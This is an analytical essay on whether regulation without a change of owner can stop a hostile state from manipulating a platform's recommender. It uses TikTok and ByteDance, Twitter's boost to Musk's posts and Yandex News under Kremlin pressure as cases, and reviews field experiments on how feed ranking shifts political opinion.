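# Whether Regulating a Platform Can Stop a Hostile State from Influencing Public Opinion through Its Recommender

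## What a recommender is and how a state can come to control one

A recommender is the software that selects and orders the items each user of an online platform sees, a list called the feed. Large platforms hold far more posts and videos than anyone could look through, so in practice the recommender decides what most people see. Every user gets a different feed, so users have no standard version to compare theirs with.

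A company that runs a recommender can therefore favour or bury a subject without announcing it, and a government that can give the company orders may be able to do the same. The dispute over this danger has centred on TikTok, the short-video app of the Chinese company ByteDance. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act (PAFACA), which required ByteDance to sell the app or have it shut out of the United States. TikTok had about 170 million monthly users there at the time, and more than a billion worldwide. The same problem arises with any platform whose owner answers to a government that the users' country regards as hostile.

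### How a recommender works

According to TikTok's website, its system selects eligible videos, predicts how the user will respond to each, ranks them, checks that adjacent videos in the feed are not too alike, and applies further rules along the way. X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its code. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) followed a single post through that code in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, which gives figures for stages that TikTok describes only in outline.

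A recommender first gathers candidate items. Each time a user opens X's main feed, the system collects about 1,700 posts, partly from accounts the user follows and partly from strangers. To find material from strangers, a recommender typically represents every item as a point in a mathematical space where similar items lie close together, estimates where the user's interests lie in that space, and fetches what is nearby. The *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026), by TikTok's engineers, describes a version in which the model first picks a region of the space and then generates points inside it. Shifting how often the model picks each region changes the mix of videos it retrieves. TikTok uses this method for one category of content, with the aim of increasing variety. The gathering stage matters on every platform because the system can't rank an item it never retrieved.

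For each candidate, a machine-learning model then estimates how likely the user is to respond in various ways. X's default model makes 15 such predictions, among them likes, replies and reposts; TikTok's include finishing a video, skipping it and following its author. The system combines the predictions into one number, the ranking score:

score = m × (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ)

Each p is a predicted probability, each w is the weight the company gives to that kind of response, and m stands for any multipliers applied afterwards. Suppose post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reply, while post B has 5% and 1%. In a file that accompanied X's 2023 release, a reply had 27 times the weight of a like. If a like counts as 1 and a reply as 27, A scores 0.154 and B scores 0.32, so B ranks first. If the company cut the reply weight to 5, A would rank first, by 0.11 to 0.10, even though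 neither post had changed.

Multipliers are blunter. The defaults in X's code multiply the score by 0.75 for a stranger's post and by 0.75 again for a reply, which leaves a stranger's reply with about 56% of its original score. Other rules remove or replace items. X drops posts older than 48 hours, and TikTok replaces a top-ranked video that resembles its neighbour too closely. People can also intervene. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit recorded that TikTok promotes particular videos ("heating") and limits others ("filtering") to serve its commercial or other goals.

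The system then learns from what the user does. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a ByteDance system that logs each click or like, matches it with the information the model had about the user and the item, and turns the pair into a training example. The system updates parts of the live model every few minutes. A recommender's behaviour on a given evening therefore depends on its code, its settings, and what users did that afternoon.

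### Manipulation by the owner and by outsiders

Companies adjust all of these stages for ordinary business reasons. Owner manipulation is a change the company makes to what the feed shows, on its own initiative or on a state's orders, for a political purpose and without telling users. Outside manipulation is an attempt by people who do not control the platform to get content promoted, for example with fake accounts or undisclosed payments.

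In 2016, Russia tried to influence American voters by manipulating social media platforms from the outside. According to Sanjay Patnaik and Robert Litan's *TikTok shows why social media companies need more regulation* (Brookings, 2023), Russian operators have boasted that only 1% of their fake accounts get caught. Patnaik and Litan argue that the risk would be far greater if an autocratic adversary owned a platform or influenced it directly.

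A law that requires platforms to find networks of fake accounts, remove them and report the numbers works better when outsiders run the accounts. The company already holds the login records, and it has reason to help the regulator because spam makes its product worse and inaction could bring a fine. The same law works badly when the company's own management orders the feed distorted, because the people who hold the records and write the report to the regulator then have something to hide. They may also be weighing the risk of a fine abroad against the risk of detention at home.

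A right for outsiders to collect their own evidence copes with this better than a duty to report, because it depends much less on the company's honesty. Employees in the regulating country might also refuse an order or leak it. But American officials predicted that staff at the separate American unit TikTok had set up to guard US data would not resist Chinese demands, even if they knew where the pressure came from. TikTok disputed this prediction.

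### How China can reach ByteDance

China has power over ByteDance through its laws, a small shareholding, the Communist Party's organisation inside the company, and the presence of many of the company's staff in China.

The legal argument usually starts from the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to assist state intelligence work and to keep its secrets. Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies demand that assistance. Articles 16 and 17 allow their officers to enter restricted premises, examine files and requisition communications equipment. Under Article 28, anyone who obstructs them risks up to fifteen days' detention or criminal prosecution. The secrecy duty matters as much to a foreign regulator as the duty to assist, because a company under such an order could not lawfully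 disclose it.

The law's protections include Article 8, which calls for respect for human rights and for the legitimate interests of organisations, and Article 27, which gives anyone the right to complain about or sue over abuses. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, doubted that these would help a company much. He found that the law gives no explicit right to refuse a demand, provides no procedure for suspending an improper one, and does not define "intelligence" or "obstruction". The drafters removed "enterprises" from the list of those who must assist, but they kept "organisations", and officers could still approach a company's employees as individual citizens.

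The statute clearly covers a demand for user records, but it would have to be read broadly to cover a demand to bury videos about Taiwan. It treats intelligence work as a way to inform state decisions and ward off threats, and none of its articles mentions publishing or ranking. Still, the vagueness Tanner describes leaves room for the broader reading. The National Security Law of 2015 adds to the pressure by requiring citizens and corporations to give the security authorities necessary support. The American research organisation CNA notes that liability under China's security laws can in some cases extend to actions outside the country.

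The state's shareholding is easy to overstate. In April 2021 a state-owned investor registered a 1% stake in Beijing ByteDance Technology, a subsidiary that holds some of the licences for Douyin (TikTok's Chinese counterpart) and the news app Toutiao (Yang and Goh, 2021). BusinessLIVE's *Beijing tightens grip with 1% stake and seat on board* (2021) reports that the deal came with one of three board seats, and that the investor's owners were a fund under China's internet regulator, the party-controlled national broadcaster and the Beijing city government's investment arm. The seat went to an official, Wu Shugang. The China Project's *TikTok is mostly owned by Americans* describes the stake as a "golden share" and cites reporting that Wu has a say over business strategy. The state holds a similar 1% stake in a key unit of Weibo, a Chinese platform resembling Twitter.

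The golden share gives the Chinese state a direct voice in part of the group's Chinese business, but no stake in TikTok or in ByteDance Ltd., the Cayman Islands parent. *Who owns TikTok's parent company?* (Cercone, 2024) rated as false a television host's claim that the Chinese government owned the parent. Any power the state has over TikTok would have to come indirectly, through what the group stands to lose in China.

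ByteDance also has an internal Communist Party committee. The American government told the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit that ByteDance's chief editor led the committee in 2022, that its members included 138 or more of the Beijing office's staff, some of them senior managers, and that the party could use it to impose its will on the company. These membership details do not show what the committee has ever asked for.

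Pressuring staff may be the most practical way for a state to control a recommender. TikTok's own witnesses told the court that employees of ByteDance subsidiaries, some of them in China, would continue to develop the recommender's source code even after all of TikTok's voluntary safeguards were in place. An official who wants a change doesn't need a board seat if the police can reach the engineers who could make it. American companies are exposed to some of this pressure too. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023), a US government body, warned that Chinese law may compel Chinese nationals who work for American firms in China to help the intelligence services. ByteDance differs in how much of the recommender's development happens in China.

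The evidence that China has used this power is weaker than the evidence that it has it. The American government said that ByteDance and TikTok's global business had censored content outside China in response to Chinese demands, but acknowledged that it had no specific intelligence that China had coerced TikTok into manipulating content in the United States. The judges found it striking that TikTok never directly denied having manipulated content at China's direction, but failing to deny something in a lawsuit is weak evidence by itself.

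### ByteDance's reply

The company has said more outside court. TikTok (2023) stated that it allows no government to influence or change its recommendation model, and that users can find videos critical of the Chinese government on the app. It also said that global institutional investors such as Carlyle Group and General Atlantic own roughly 60% of ByteDance, employees own another 20%, and the founder owns the rest. No member of the five-person board belongs to a government or state body, and four represent investors. ByteDance says it has no single global headquarters, and TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, runs the app from Singapore. Chew told Congress in March 2023 that ByteDance "is not an agent of China or any other country" (Fortune, 2023).

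The founder, Zhang Yiming, owns about 21% of the company. He lives in Singapore but has kept his Chinese citizenship, according to ByteDance's own lawsuit against the American government (Fortune, 2024). This matters because the intelligence law's duty to assist applies to every citizen. In 2018, while he still ran ByteDance, Zhang publicly promised to support Communist Party ideology, according to Brookings.

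ByteDance's ownership figures are good evidence that the Chinese state does not own the company, but they do little to show that the state cannot command it. An American fund with a large holding can vote for directors, but it cannot protect an engineer in Beijing from a summons. The investors do give ByteDance a strong commercial reason to resist political orders, since the company could lose its foreign markets if manipulation were proven. The ownership figures do not show whether this reason would outweigh a direct order from Beijing.

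### Regulating the platform or changing its owner

Platform-level regulation means rules that leave the owner in place. Such rules can require a company to assess risks, submit to audits, keep data in the users' country or offer a choice of ranking. This category also includes Project Texas, TikTok's plan for the American company Oracle to hold US data and inspect the code while ByteDance remained the owner. The alternative is to change or remove the owner by forcing a sale, limiting foreign shareholdings or blocking the platform.

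Platform-level rules work only if someone notices a breach. When American officials turned down TikTok's proposed security agreement, they said that they lacked the visibility and resources to monitor it, and that accepting it would have meant trusting ByteDance. A sale doesn't depend on detecting breaches by the old owner, but it has to end the old owner's control in practice. It also might not improve the feed. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit observed that a new owner could circulate the same mix of content as before, since PAFACA targeted covert Chinese control and did not regulate content. Patnaik and Litan wanted to combine privacy law and a duty of care for all social media companies with limits on ownership and influence by autocratic governments.

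The United States has tried several of these measures in turn:

- August 2020: President Trump orders ByteDance to divest TikTok's American assets. Courts block a separate order against transactions with the company.
- 2021–2022: TikTok negotiates a security agreement with the Biden administration, which finds the final proposal insufficient.
- April 2024: PAFACA becomes law.
- December 2024: The D.C. Circuit upholds it.
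- January 2025: The Supreme Court does the same. Trump, back in office, suspends enforcement.
- January 2026: A joint venture under majority-American ownership takes over TikTok's US operations; ByteDance keeps just under 20%, McNamara (2026) reported.
- July 2026: Government lawyers say the administration can use TikTok again despite a 2022 ban on government devices, according to Techdirt's *Bytedance stories*.

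Whether regulation could have worked without a change of owner depends on the answers to four questions. Can an owner steer a feed towards a political end? Does steering change what people think, or only what they watch? Can anyone outside the company detect it? Can a rule prevent it while the owner stays? If steering barely changes opinion, light rules may be enough. If it does change opinion but outsiders can reliably detect it, audits and fines can have some effect. Regulation would be hardest if steering worked and left no trace, because a regulator would then have almost no way to enforce a rule against the owner.

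## How an owner can change what a feed shows

An owner could change what a feed shows for political purposes by using the controls that staff already use for business. These controls differ in what users would notice and in what evidence a change would leave inside the company.

### Where an owner can intervene

An owner can intervene earliest by changing which posts are eligible for recommendation. If staff remove a source or subject from the pool of candidates, users never see it, and the ranking model works normally on whatever is left. The change is recorded in a list or filter rule, perhaps with a history of who edited it, so an inspector who read only the ranking code would miss it.

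Multipliers on ranking scores are gentler. They remove nothing, but they move some posts up and others down to where few people scroll. The multiplier may be a single number in a settings file, but the system also has to identify which posts to apply it to. Demoting videos about Taiwan, for example, requires a list of accounts or a classifier that recognises the subject, and either is harder to explain away than a number.

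With manual promotion, an employee picks a video and the system pushes it into people's feeds, where it looks like any other recommendation. The tool can log who chose the video and when, but not the real motive, so a video pushed to please a government may leave the same log entry as one pushed to please an advertiser.

Moderation rules determine what reviewers and automated filters do with a post, from deleting it to leaving it up but keeping it out of the feed. These rules leave more records than the other ways of changing a feed, because the company has to write them down for its moderators and store a label for each video it restricts. More people are also in a position to leak them.

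A subtler method is to change the model's training goal. A recommender trained to favour videos that viewers call uplifting would probably rank footage of protests lower than one trained to maximise viewing time, even though nobody had mentioned protests. Users would notice at most a gradual change in the feed's mood. The company would hold the training settings and trial results, and it would have a respectable commercial reason for the change.

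Staff could also tamper with the training data. If they discarded half the likes on one side's videos, the model would underestimate how much people enjoy those videos and rank them lower. The evidence would be in the data-processing jobs and the raw logs, for as long as the company kept them. After training, the bias would be spread across the model's parameters rather than written in any line of code.

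Search results and comments usually have their own ranking systems. Someone who looks up an event will tend to read the top results first, and the order of the comments shapes what they think other viewers believe. If an owner changed either ranking, the settings for that system would show it, but an inspection of only the main feed would miss them. Commercial disputes suggest that such cases move slowly. *Enchanted by the Algorithm* (Larin and Zimin, 2026) recounts that the European Commission took seven years to establish that Google had put its own shopping service ahead of rivals in search results, and fined the company €2.4 billion for it in 2017.

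### What a small change adds up to

Let p be the share of items on an issue that favour one side. Suppose the owner multiplies the exposure weight of those items by m, so that the system shows each of them m times as often relative to the other side's items. The favoured side's new share is:

new share = mp / (mp + 1 − p)

With an even split (p = 0.5) and m = 1.5, this comes to 0.75 / 1.25, or 60%. Cutting the other side's weight by a third has the same effect. A fringe position gains less. At m = 1.5, a position that starts at 10% rises to about 14%, and it would need m = 9 to reach half.

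If each of TikTok's 170 million monthly American users saw 100 videos a day and 1% of those concerned a given issue, videos on that issue would get 170 million views a day. An even feed would give each side 85 million. A feed that gave one side 60% would raise its total to 102 million by switching 17 million views a day from the other side, or one in a thousand of all the videos shown. A single user would see about 18 videos favouring that side in a month instead of 15.

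These figures assume that every monthly user opens the app daily, that every video on the issue takes one of two sides, and that the issue's share of the feed stays at 1%. If the boosted videos displaced unrelated videos as readily as opposing ones, that share would grow. The split would still be 60 to 40, but the favoured side would gain about 42 million views a day and the other side would lose almost none.

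The formula also makes exposure proportional to weight. A real recommender sorts by score, so multiplying a video's score by 1.5 could move it to the top of one user's feed and make no difference to another's. The formula also leaves out how the model learns from viewers' reactions. The model would promote the boosted videos further on its own if viewers liked them, and would partly undo the boost if viewers skipped them.

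### Heating

In January 2023 Forbes reported that staff at TikTok and ByteDance could use a tool called heating to push a chosen video into users' feeds by hand until it reached a set number of views. The report drew on internal documents and six current and former employees. Gizmodo's *Behind the Scenes, TikTok Employees Are Pulling the Strings of Virality* reported that heated videos carried no label and, according to an internal document, made up 1–2% of all daily video views. Using the example's viewing figures, that would be 170 to 340 million views a day, at least ten times as many as the multiplier moved.

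The company's written policy allowed employees to use heating to attract influencers, promote diverse content or "push important information", a phrase that could cover almost anything. Some employees broke the policy by promoting their own or their spouses' accounts, and one account got more than 3 million views this way. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Public Redacted Brief for Respondent* (2024), which defended PAFACA in court, cited reporting that employees in China had abused the tool.

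TikTok told Gizmodo that it promoted some videos to diversify what people saw and to introduce celebrities and new creators. It said only a few people, all in the United States, could approve promotion there, and that promoted content made up about 0.002% of videos in the main feed. This figure does not necessarily contradict the internal document, since a few videos can get many views. TikTok later told the D.C. Circuit that a person reviewed every video before promotion and that its separate American data-security unit approved each decision to promote or demote content in the United States.

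None of the reported uses involved a government; they served commercial purposes or employees' own interests. Still, a written policy did not stop staff from misusing the tool. Heating also illustrates American officials' argument to the D.C. Circuit that even if someone could verify every line of source code, China could exert influence through commercial features that a code review would not identify.

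### TikTok's moderation rules of 2019

In September 2019 the Guardian reported on leaked TikTok rules for moderators. The banned subjects included Tiananmen Square, Tibetan independence, the Falun Gong spiritual movement and "criticism/attack towards policies, social rules of any country", according to The China Project's *TikTok censorship instructions*. Gayde, in *Documents reveal TikTok censored numerous videos for the Chinese Government*, notes that moderators removed some posts as violations and marked others "visible to self", which meant that only the people who posted them could watch them. ByteDance replied that it had taken a blunt approach to minimising conflict in the app's early days, that these rules were out of date, and that the current ones named no countries or issues.

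Two months later, *Cheerfulness and censorship*, an article in the German publication Netzpolitik, described a finer set of labels. It drew on several versions of the rules and a source whose employment contract Netzpolitik had checked. A video marked "not recommend" stayed out of the main feed, and one marked "not for feed" also ranked lower in searches. "Risk" labels limited a video in particular regions, and "featured" marked one that the marketing department wanted to promote. Reviewers checked a video as it spread, first after 50 to 150 views, again at 8,000 to 15,000, and again at about 20,000. TikTok confirmed that German-speaking staff in Beijing moderated German videos at night.

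Earlier versions of the rules had limited the reach of criticism of political systems and footage of protests in general. The revised version dropped the general restriction, but moderators could still keep footage of a demonstration out of the feed if violence seemed possible. TikTok denied moderating on political grounds and said that no foreign government influenced its decisions. When the reporters asked about keeping protest videos out of the feed, the company replied that it did not remove them, which did not answer the question because a video can stay on the platform without appearing in the feed.

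Netzpolitik's source also said that moderators' labels helped build automated moderation. TikTok denied using the labels to train an AI system. If the source was right, software could have kept applying a rule after the company deleted it from the handbook.

The Intercept's *TikTok Told Moderators to Suppress Posts by "Ugly" People and the Poor* reported on a further leak, which included rules for livestreams. The rules imposed a permanent ban for harming "national honor" or distorting a country's history, with Tiananmen Square as an example. The documents appeared to have been drafted in Chinese, and sources said that they were in use until at least late 2019. TikTok said that most of the livestream rules were no longer in use or seemed never to have applied. Another document instructed moderators to hold back posts by people who looked poor or unattractive, because they might put off new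 users. Reuter and Köver, in *Stop complaining about us!*, found that the company had also slowed the spread of videos that criticised TikTok or named its competitors. TikTok used much the same moderation process for political restrictions and marketing decisions.

None of these reports describes a written order from a Chinese official, and there may not have been one. According to a Washington Post investigation cited by the U.S. Department of Justice, moderators in Beijing had the final say as of 2019 and overrode American colleagues out of caution, because the Chinese authorities had penalised other ByteDance apps. A company that guesses what the state wants can produce the same result without an order that an investigator could later find.

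### The boost to Elon Musk's posts

The fastest documented change to a feed by its owner took about a day. On the evening of the Super Bowl in February 2023, a post by President Biden drew nearly 29 million views on Twitter, while one by Elon Musk, who owned the company, drew about 9 million. Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system* reported, from interviews and internal documents, that Musk flew back to California that night, that his deputies told engineers to fix the problem or lose their jobs, and that about 80 people worked on it.

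By Monday afternoon, new code let Musk's posts bypass the usual filters and multiplied their scores by 1,000. It also exempted his account from the rules that stop any one person from flooding the feed. In the exposure formula, m = 1,000 would raise a source's share of the feed from one item in a thousand to half. Users noticed at once, and the company lowered the factor within days.

Mollman (2023) wrote in *Elon Musk says Twitter will sue a 'disgruntled employee'* that Musk called the report "bogus" and blamed a disgruntled employee. Musk said that his views and likes over six months showed no abnormal boost, and that a bug had briefly given replies the same prominence as main posts. The reporters stood by their story. The bug Musk described could explain some of what users saw, but not the multiplier that Platformer reported.

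No state was involved, and the owner seems to have acted more out of vanity than for political reasons. The episode shows how quickly a determined owner can act and what evidence a hasty change leaves: staff messages, a change in the code, and dozens of resentful witnesses. An owner who settled for a factor of 1.5 and relied on a few trusted engineers would leave much less evidence.

### Yandex News

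The clearest case of a state shaping a ranking through a private company comes from Russia. The search company Yandex showed five top stories from its news service on its homepage, which about 20 million people saw each day in 2017. Yandex said an algorithm chose the stories.

Officials from the presidential administration first visited Yandex in 2008, soon after Russia's war with Georgia over South Ossetia. *Toxic assets*, an investigation for the news site Meduza (Reiter, 2022), reported that they asked Yandex to feature only sources approved by the Kremlin and to give them access to the homepage's controls "in the event of war". Yandex talked its way out of both requests. In 2015 an official asked it to feature no more than three to five approved sources. According to an employee who helped compile the list, the two sides settled on 15, including some chosen only because the administration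 liked them. Yandex again refused to hand over direct access, and it kept the list to use if necessary.

From January 2017, a law made news aggregators with more than a million daily visitors liable for everything they displayed unless it came from outlets registered with the state media regulator. Former employees told Reiter that the company's leaders felt they could no longer resist and put the list into effect.

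On 26 March 2017, police detained hundreds of people at anti-corruption protests in Moscow. A headline about the protests appeared briefly on Yandex's homepage, then disappeared for hours, while the top stories included one about Russia's Eurovision contestant. Yandex denied any manual interference. Four experts, two of them former Yandex employees, found the denial credible but incomplete, according to The Moscow Times' *How a new law is making it difficult for Russia's news aggregators*. The algorithm ranked stories partly by how many outlets covered them and how authoritative those outlets were. State media had largely ignored the protests, and the new law had excluded many of the outlets that would have covered them. The algorithm could therefore have kept the largest protests in years out of the top stories without manual interference.

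Daucé and Loveluck (2021), in *Codes of conduct for algorithmic news recommendation*, recorded the news on Yandex's homepage every two hours in June 2020 and collected 3,011 items. All of them came from 14 outlets, although Yandex's public database listed 7,107 sources, and the same 14 supplied all the homepage news through December. Former employees later named 13 of the 15 outlets on the secret list to Reiter, and 11 of those are among the 14. The study had detected the list's effect well before insiders described it publicly, but it could not show who had drawn up the list. When Reiter asked Yandex about a list, the company described its automatic selection and the registration law but did not say whether the list existed.

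After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Lev Gershenzon, a former head of Yandex's news service, wrote that at least 30 million users were seeing a homepage on which there was no war. Some staff wanted the news removed. Managers answered that this would destroy the company, and people close to the company feared nationalisation. In April, Yandex announced that it was selling the service to VK, a company run by the son of a senior Kremlin official.

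Yandex had a Dutch-registered parent, and its shares traded on New York's NASDAQ exchange. Neither protected its homepage from state control, which weakens the argument that ByteDance's foreign investors and Cayman Islands registration would protect TikTok. The comparison is limited because Russia was controlling what Russians read, through a law that openly applied to the service, while China would have to influence a foreign audience in secret.

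### Why there may be nothing to find

Demotion is harder for users to detect than removal. When a post is removed, its author can see that it is gone, can show others that it used to be there, and may be able to appeal. A demoted post stays at the same address, and the only sign is fewer views than expected, which has many innocent explanations. Musk's views per post ranged from under 8 million to 118 million within a few weeks. Engineers with full access to Twitter's systems spent a night testing theories about why his reach had fallen, and an ordinary user has much less information.

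Viewers would also struggle to detect the tilt. In the worked example, a user of the tilted feed sees about 18 favourable videos out of 30 in a month. If each video were an independent coin toss, an untouched feed would show 18 or more favourable videos about 18% of the time. To detect the tilt, someone would have to pool the feeds of many users and have some idea of the split in an untouched feed.

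A tool that nobody has yet used for politics is even harder to detect. The U.S. Department of Justice argued that China would have most reason to exploit TikTok "in moments of extreme importance", and compared this with Chinese state hackers who had broken into American energy and water networks to wait for the right time. Until such a moment, TikTok would use heating, multipliers and moderation labels only for business reasons, and tests would find no bias towards Beijing. Those tests can't rule out later manipulation, because they measure only what the feed is doing at the time. Yandex's list is a small real example. Officials and the company agreed on it in 2015, but it changed nothing on the homepage until the company started using it.

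This argument's weakness is that no evidence could refute it. A clean record is equally consistent with a company that would never comply with a state's demands and one that has not yet received any. The capability would also be harder to use than to have. An owner with only a week to change people's minds would need a large boost, which would attract attention, especially in a crisis, when journalists and officials are watching. A small boost might go unnoticed but would have little time to change opinion.

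Regulators can nevertheless examine the capability before anyone uses it. They can ask who is able to promote a video or alter a multiplier, how quickly a change reaches users, and whether the logs are stored where the owner can't edit them. The answers would show how easily the company could carry out an order, but not whether it will receive one.

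## Whether changing a feed changes opinions

Field trials have found that changing a feed can change political opinions slightly, though some trials detected no change. In a typical trial, researchers alter the feeds of a randomly chosen group of users, leave the other participants' feeds alone, and later ask everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, any difference between the groups' answers that is too large to be due to chance should come from the feed.

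Researchers usually report these differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average. If opinion on a question follows a bell curve and the country is evenly split, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations would move about 4 people in 100 from one side to the other, and a shift of 0.03 would move about 1 in 100.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, showed a group of consenting users the newest posts first instead of the usual ranked feed. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports that these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw less abuse and more posts from moderate friends.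 Yet their views on issues, hostility towards the other party, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly over three months.

Guess described the evidence of effects on attitudes as "limited", according to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (2023). Much of the public discussion was less careful and was only about whether ranking "has an effect". In *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, Tom Cunningham, an economist who had worked at Facebook and Twitter, objected to this.

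Cunningham argued that people should read the result as "smaller than 0.03 standard deviations", roughly the largest effect on hostility between the parties that Meta's 2020 trials did not rule out. By the rough translation above, an effect just under that limit could still move one person in a hundred.

Researchers then disputed what the trial had compared. It ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, when Facebook made 63 emergency changes to its feed to limit false claims of election fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the published study had not reported these changes, although they altered the comparison group's feed. Guess and colleagues had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. In a separate Meta dataset, the share of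 news views that went to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% around the same time, so the emergency changes may explain much of the gap. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because the teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and studied periods that only partly overlapped.

The criticism weakens the finding on attitudes less, because participants' opinions did not detectably differ, whatever caused the difference in the content they saw. But the trial only compared chronological order with a feed that Facebook had temporarily cleaned up, and the result might have been different in an ordinary month.

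Facebook had said publicly that it was changing its algorithm. Courthouse News reported that Michael Wagner, the study's independent observer, told the editor of *Science* that the researchers had not widely discussed the changes. Meta said it had been forthcoming. Bagchi and colleagues noted that the public still does not know when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did. They also warned that a company that knows it is being studied could adjust its feed to look better.

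### Re-ranking hostile posts

Switching to chronological order changes everything in the feed at once. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested a narrower change on X in the summer of 2024. *Science* published a later version of the paper in 2025. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed before they saw it. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as animosity towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and classed a post as hostile if it had at least four.

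The study had 1,256 participants in two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. In one, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, and in the other it added more of them, matched to the participant's own politics. The treatment began after three days with an unaltered feed and ran for a week. Participants then rated their feelings towards the other party's supporters on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

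Pushing hostile posts down the feed warmed those feelings by 2.1 degrees, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) from 0.2 to 4.1. Adding hostile posts cooled them by 2.5 degrees, with an interval from 0.2 to 4.8. Both intervals start just above zero, so the true effects could be tiny or nearly twice the estimates. The extra posts also made people angrier and sadder while scrolling, but this had faded by the final survey.

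The extension added an average of only about 11 posts a day, while participants viewed around 158. When asked afterwards whether the extension had affected their experience of X, 74% of participants said they had noticed nothing, and the others guessed at changes the researchers had not made. A platform owner could therefore make people angrier with each other without most users noticing. The experiment is weaker evidence that an owner could change people's minds, because the added posts pushed participants further in a direction they already leaned.

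A week is also a short time, and *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a similar extension on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election, with 9,386 participants. It compared each platform's normal ranking with five alternatives designed to improve political life. One promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity, another replaced political posts with ones that both Republicans and Democrats would probably value, and a third inserted stories from 95 credible news outlets.

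Taken together, the five rankings reduced hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees. Only two had a statistically significant effect on their own: the one that added news, and one that promoted constructive posts while demoting toxic ones. Each reduced hostility by a little over 0.04 standard deviations. The researchers found no effect on news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for political violence.

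The effect measured in the trial was probably smaller than a platform could achieve, because the extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones, and because the researchers could not change what anyone posted. However, the participants had agreed to install the software and kept it for at least a week, so they may not resemble ordinary users.

### Switching X's recommender on and off

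These trials tested rankings that researchers had invented, but *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of one that a platform was already using. In 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one or the other, without the company's cooperation, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

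About three quarters of the participants had been using the ranked feed beforehand. When the researchers moved some of them to the chronological feed, their political views did not change detectably, which agrees with the Meta trial. The other quarter had been using the chronological feed, and those whom the researchers moved to the ranked one did change:

- Their policy priorities became more conservative by 0.11 standard deviations (interval 0.02 to 0.20).
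- They became more likely to see the criminal investigations into Donald Trump as unacceptable, by 0.08 (0.01 to 0.16).
- Their views of the war in Ukraine moved towards the Kremlin's by 0.12 (0.03 to 0.21). They were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to hold a positive view of President Zelensky (1.8 to 13.0).

Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other one.

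The researchers also found that posts from news organisations appeared 58% less often in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and posts from political activists 27% more often. Conservative posts made up 34% of political posts in the ranked feed and 31% in the chronological one. In the exposure formula used earlier for a tilted feed, that difference corresponds to a multiplier of only about 1.14. The tilt may not account for the whole effect on opinions, though, because the two feeds differed in many other ways.

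People who moved to the ranked feed also started following more conservative activists. By the end of the trial, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Turning the recommender off doesn't remove the accounts people followed while it was on, which may be why turning it off had so little effect.

Another possible explanation is that people who had deliberately chosen the chronological feed react differently from people who had kept the default. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded differences and got similar results, but they could not rule out differences in personality. The effects seem to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

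The trial provides no evidence that X designed its ranking to help Trump or Russia. Earlier research had found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content before Elon Musk bought the company, and a system designed only to maximise likes and replies might produce the same tilt. The size of the effect matters more than the motive when assessing the risk of hostile control. The recommender measurably shifted opinion on a war in seven weeks, and the company's staff could have built the same tilt on purpose.

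### Short video

There is less evidence on short video. Browser extensions can't re-rank the feeds inside phone apps, so researchers have had to study their effects indirectly. In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube, and encouraged some of them to follow five progressive-minded video creators from August to December 2024. Others received recommendations for creators who almost never mentioned politics, or no recommendations.

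Recommendations alone had little effect on viewing. The main results come from participants who could also earn $20 every two weeks by answering questions about videos by the creators assigned to them. They watched about 11 to 15 videos by each creator over the trial. Among those who shared their YouTube histories, the assigned progressive creators accounted for about 6% of the videos they watched on YouTube.

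Around the election, people who had followed progressive creators held policy views about 0.1 standard deviations more liberal than people who had followed non-political creators. Part of that gap arose because the second group became more conservative, perhaps from spending more time on platforms where right-wing content was doing well. The differences in attitudes had shrunk by January, but when the researchers asked participants to donate to a cause, having followed progressive creators still raised donations to liberal causes, relative to conservative ones, by around 10 percentage points. Following them made no significant difference to whether people voted or protested.

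Creators who rarely discussed politics persuaded people about as well as those who usually did. Only about 20% of the first group's videos were political, compared with 77% of the second group's, so each political video from the first group probably had much more effect. Participants also rated the first group as more trustworthy. If a fifth of the videos they watched were political, they saw only 11 to 15 political videos in five months. In the earlier worked example, a 60–40 tilt gave each user about three extra favourable videos a month, or 15 over the same period.

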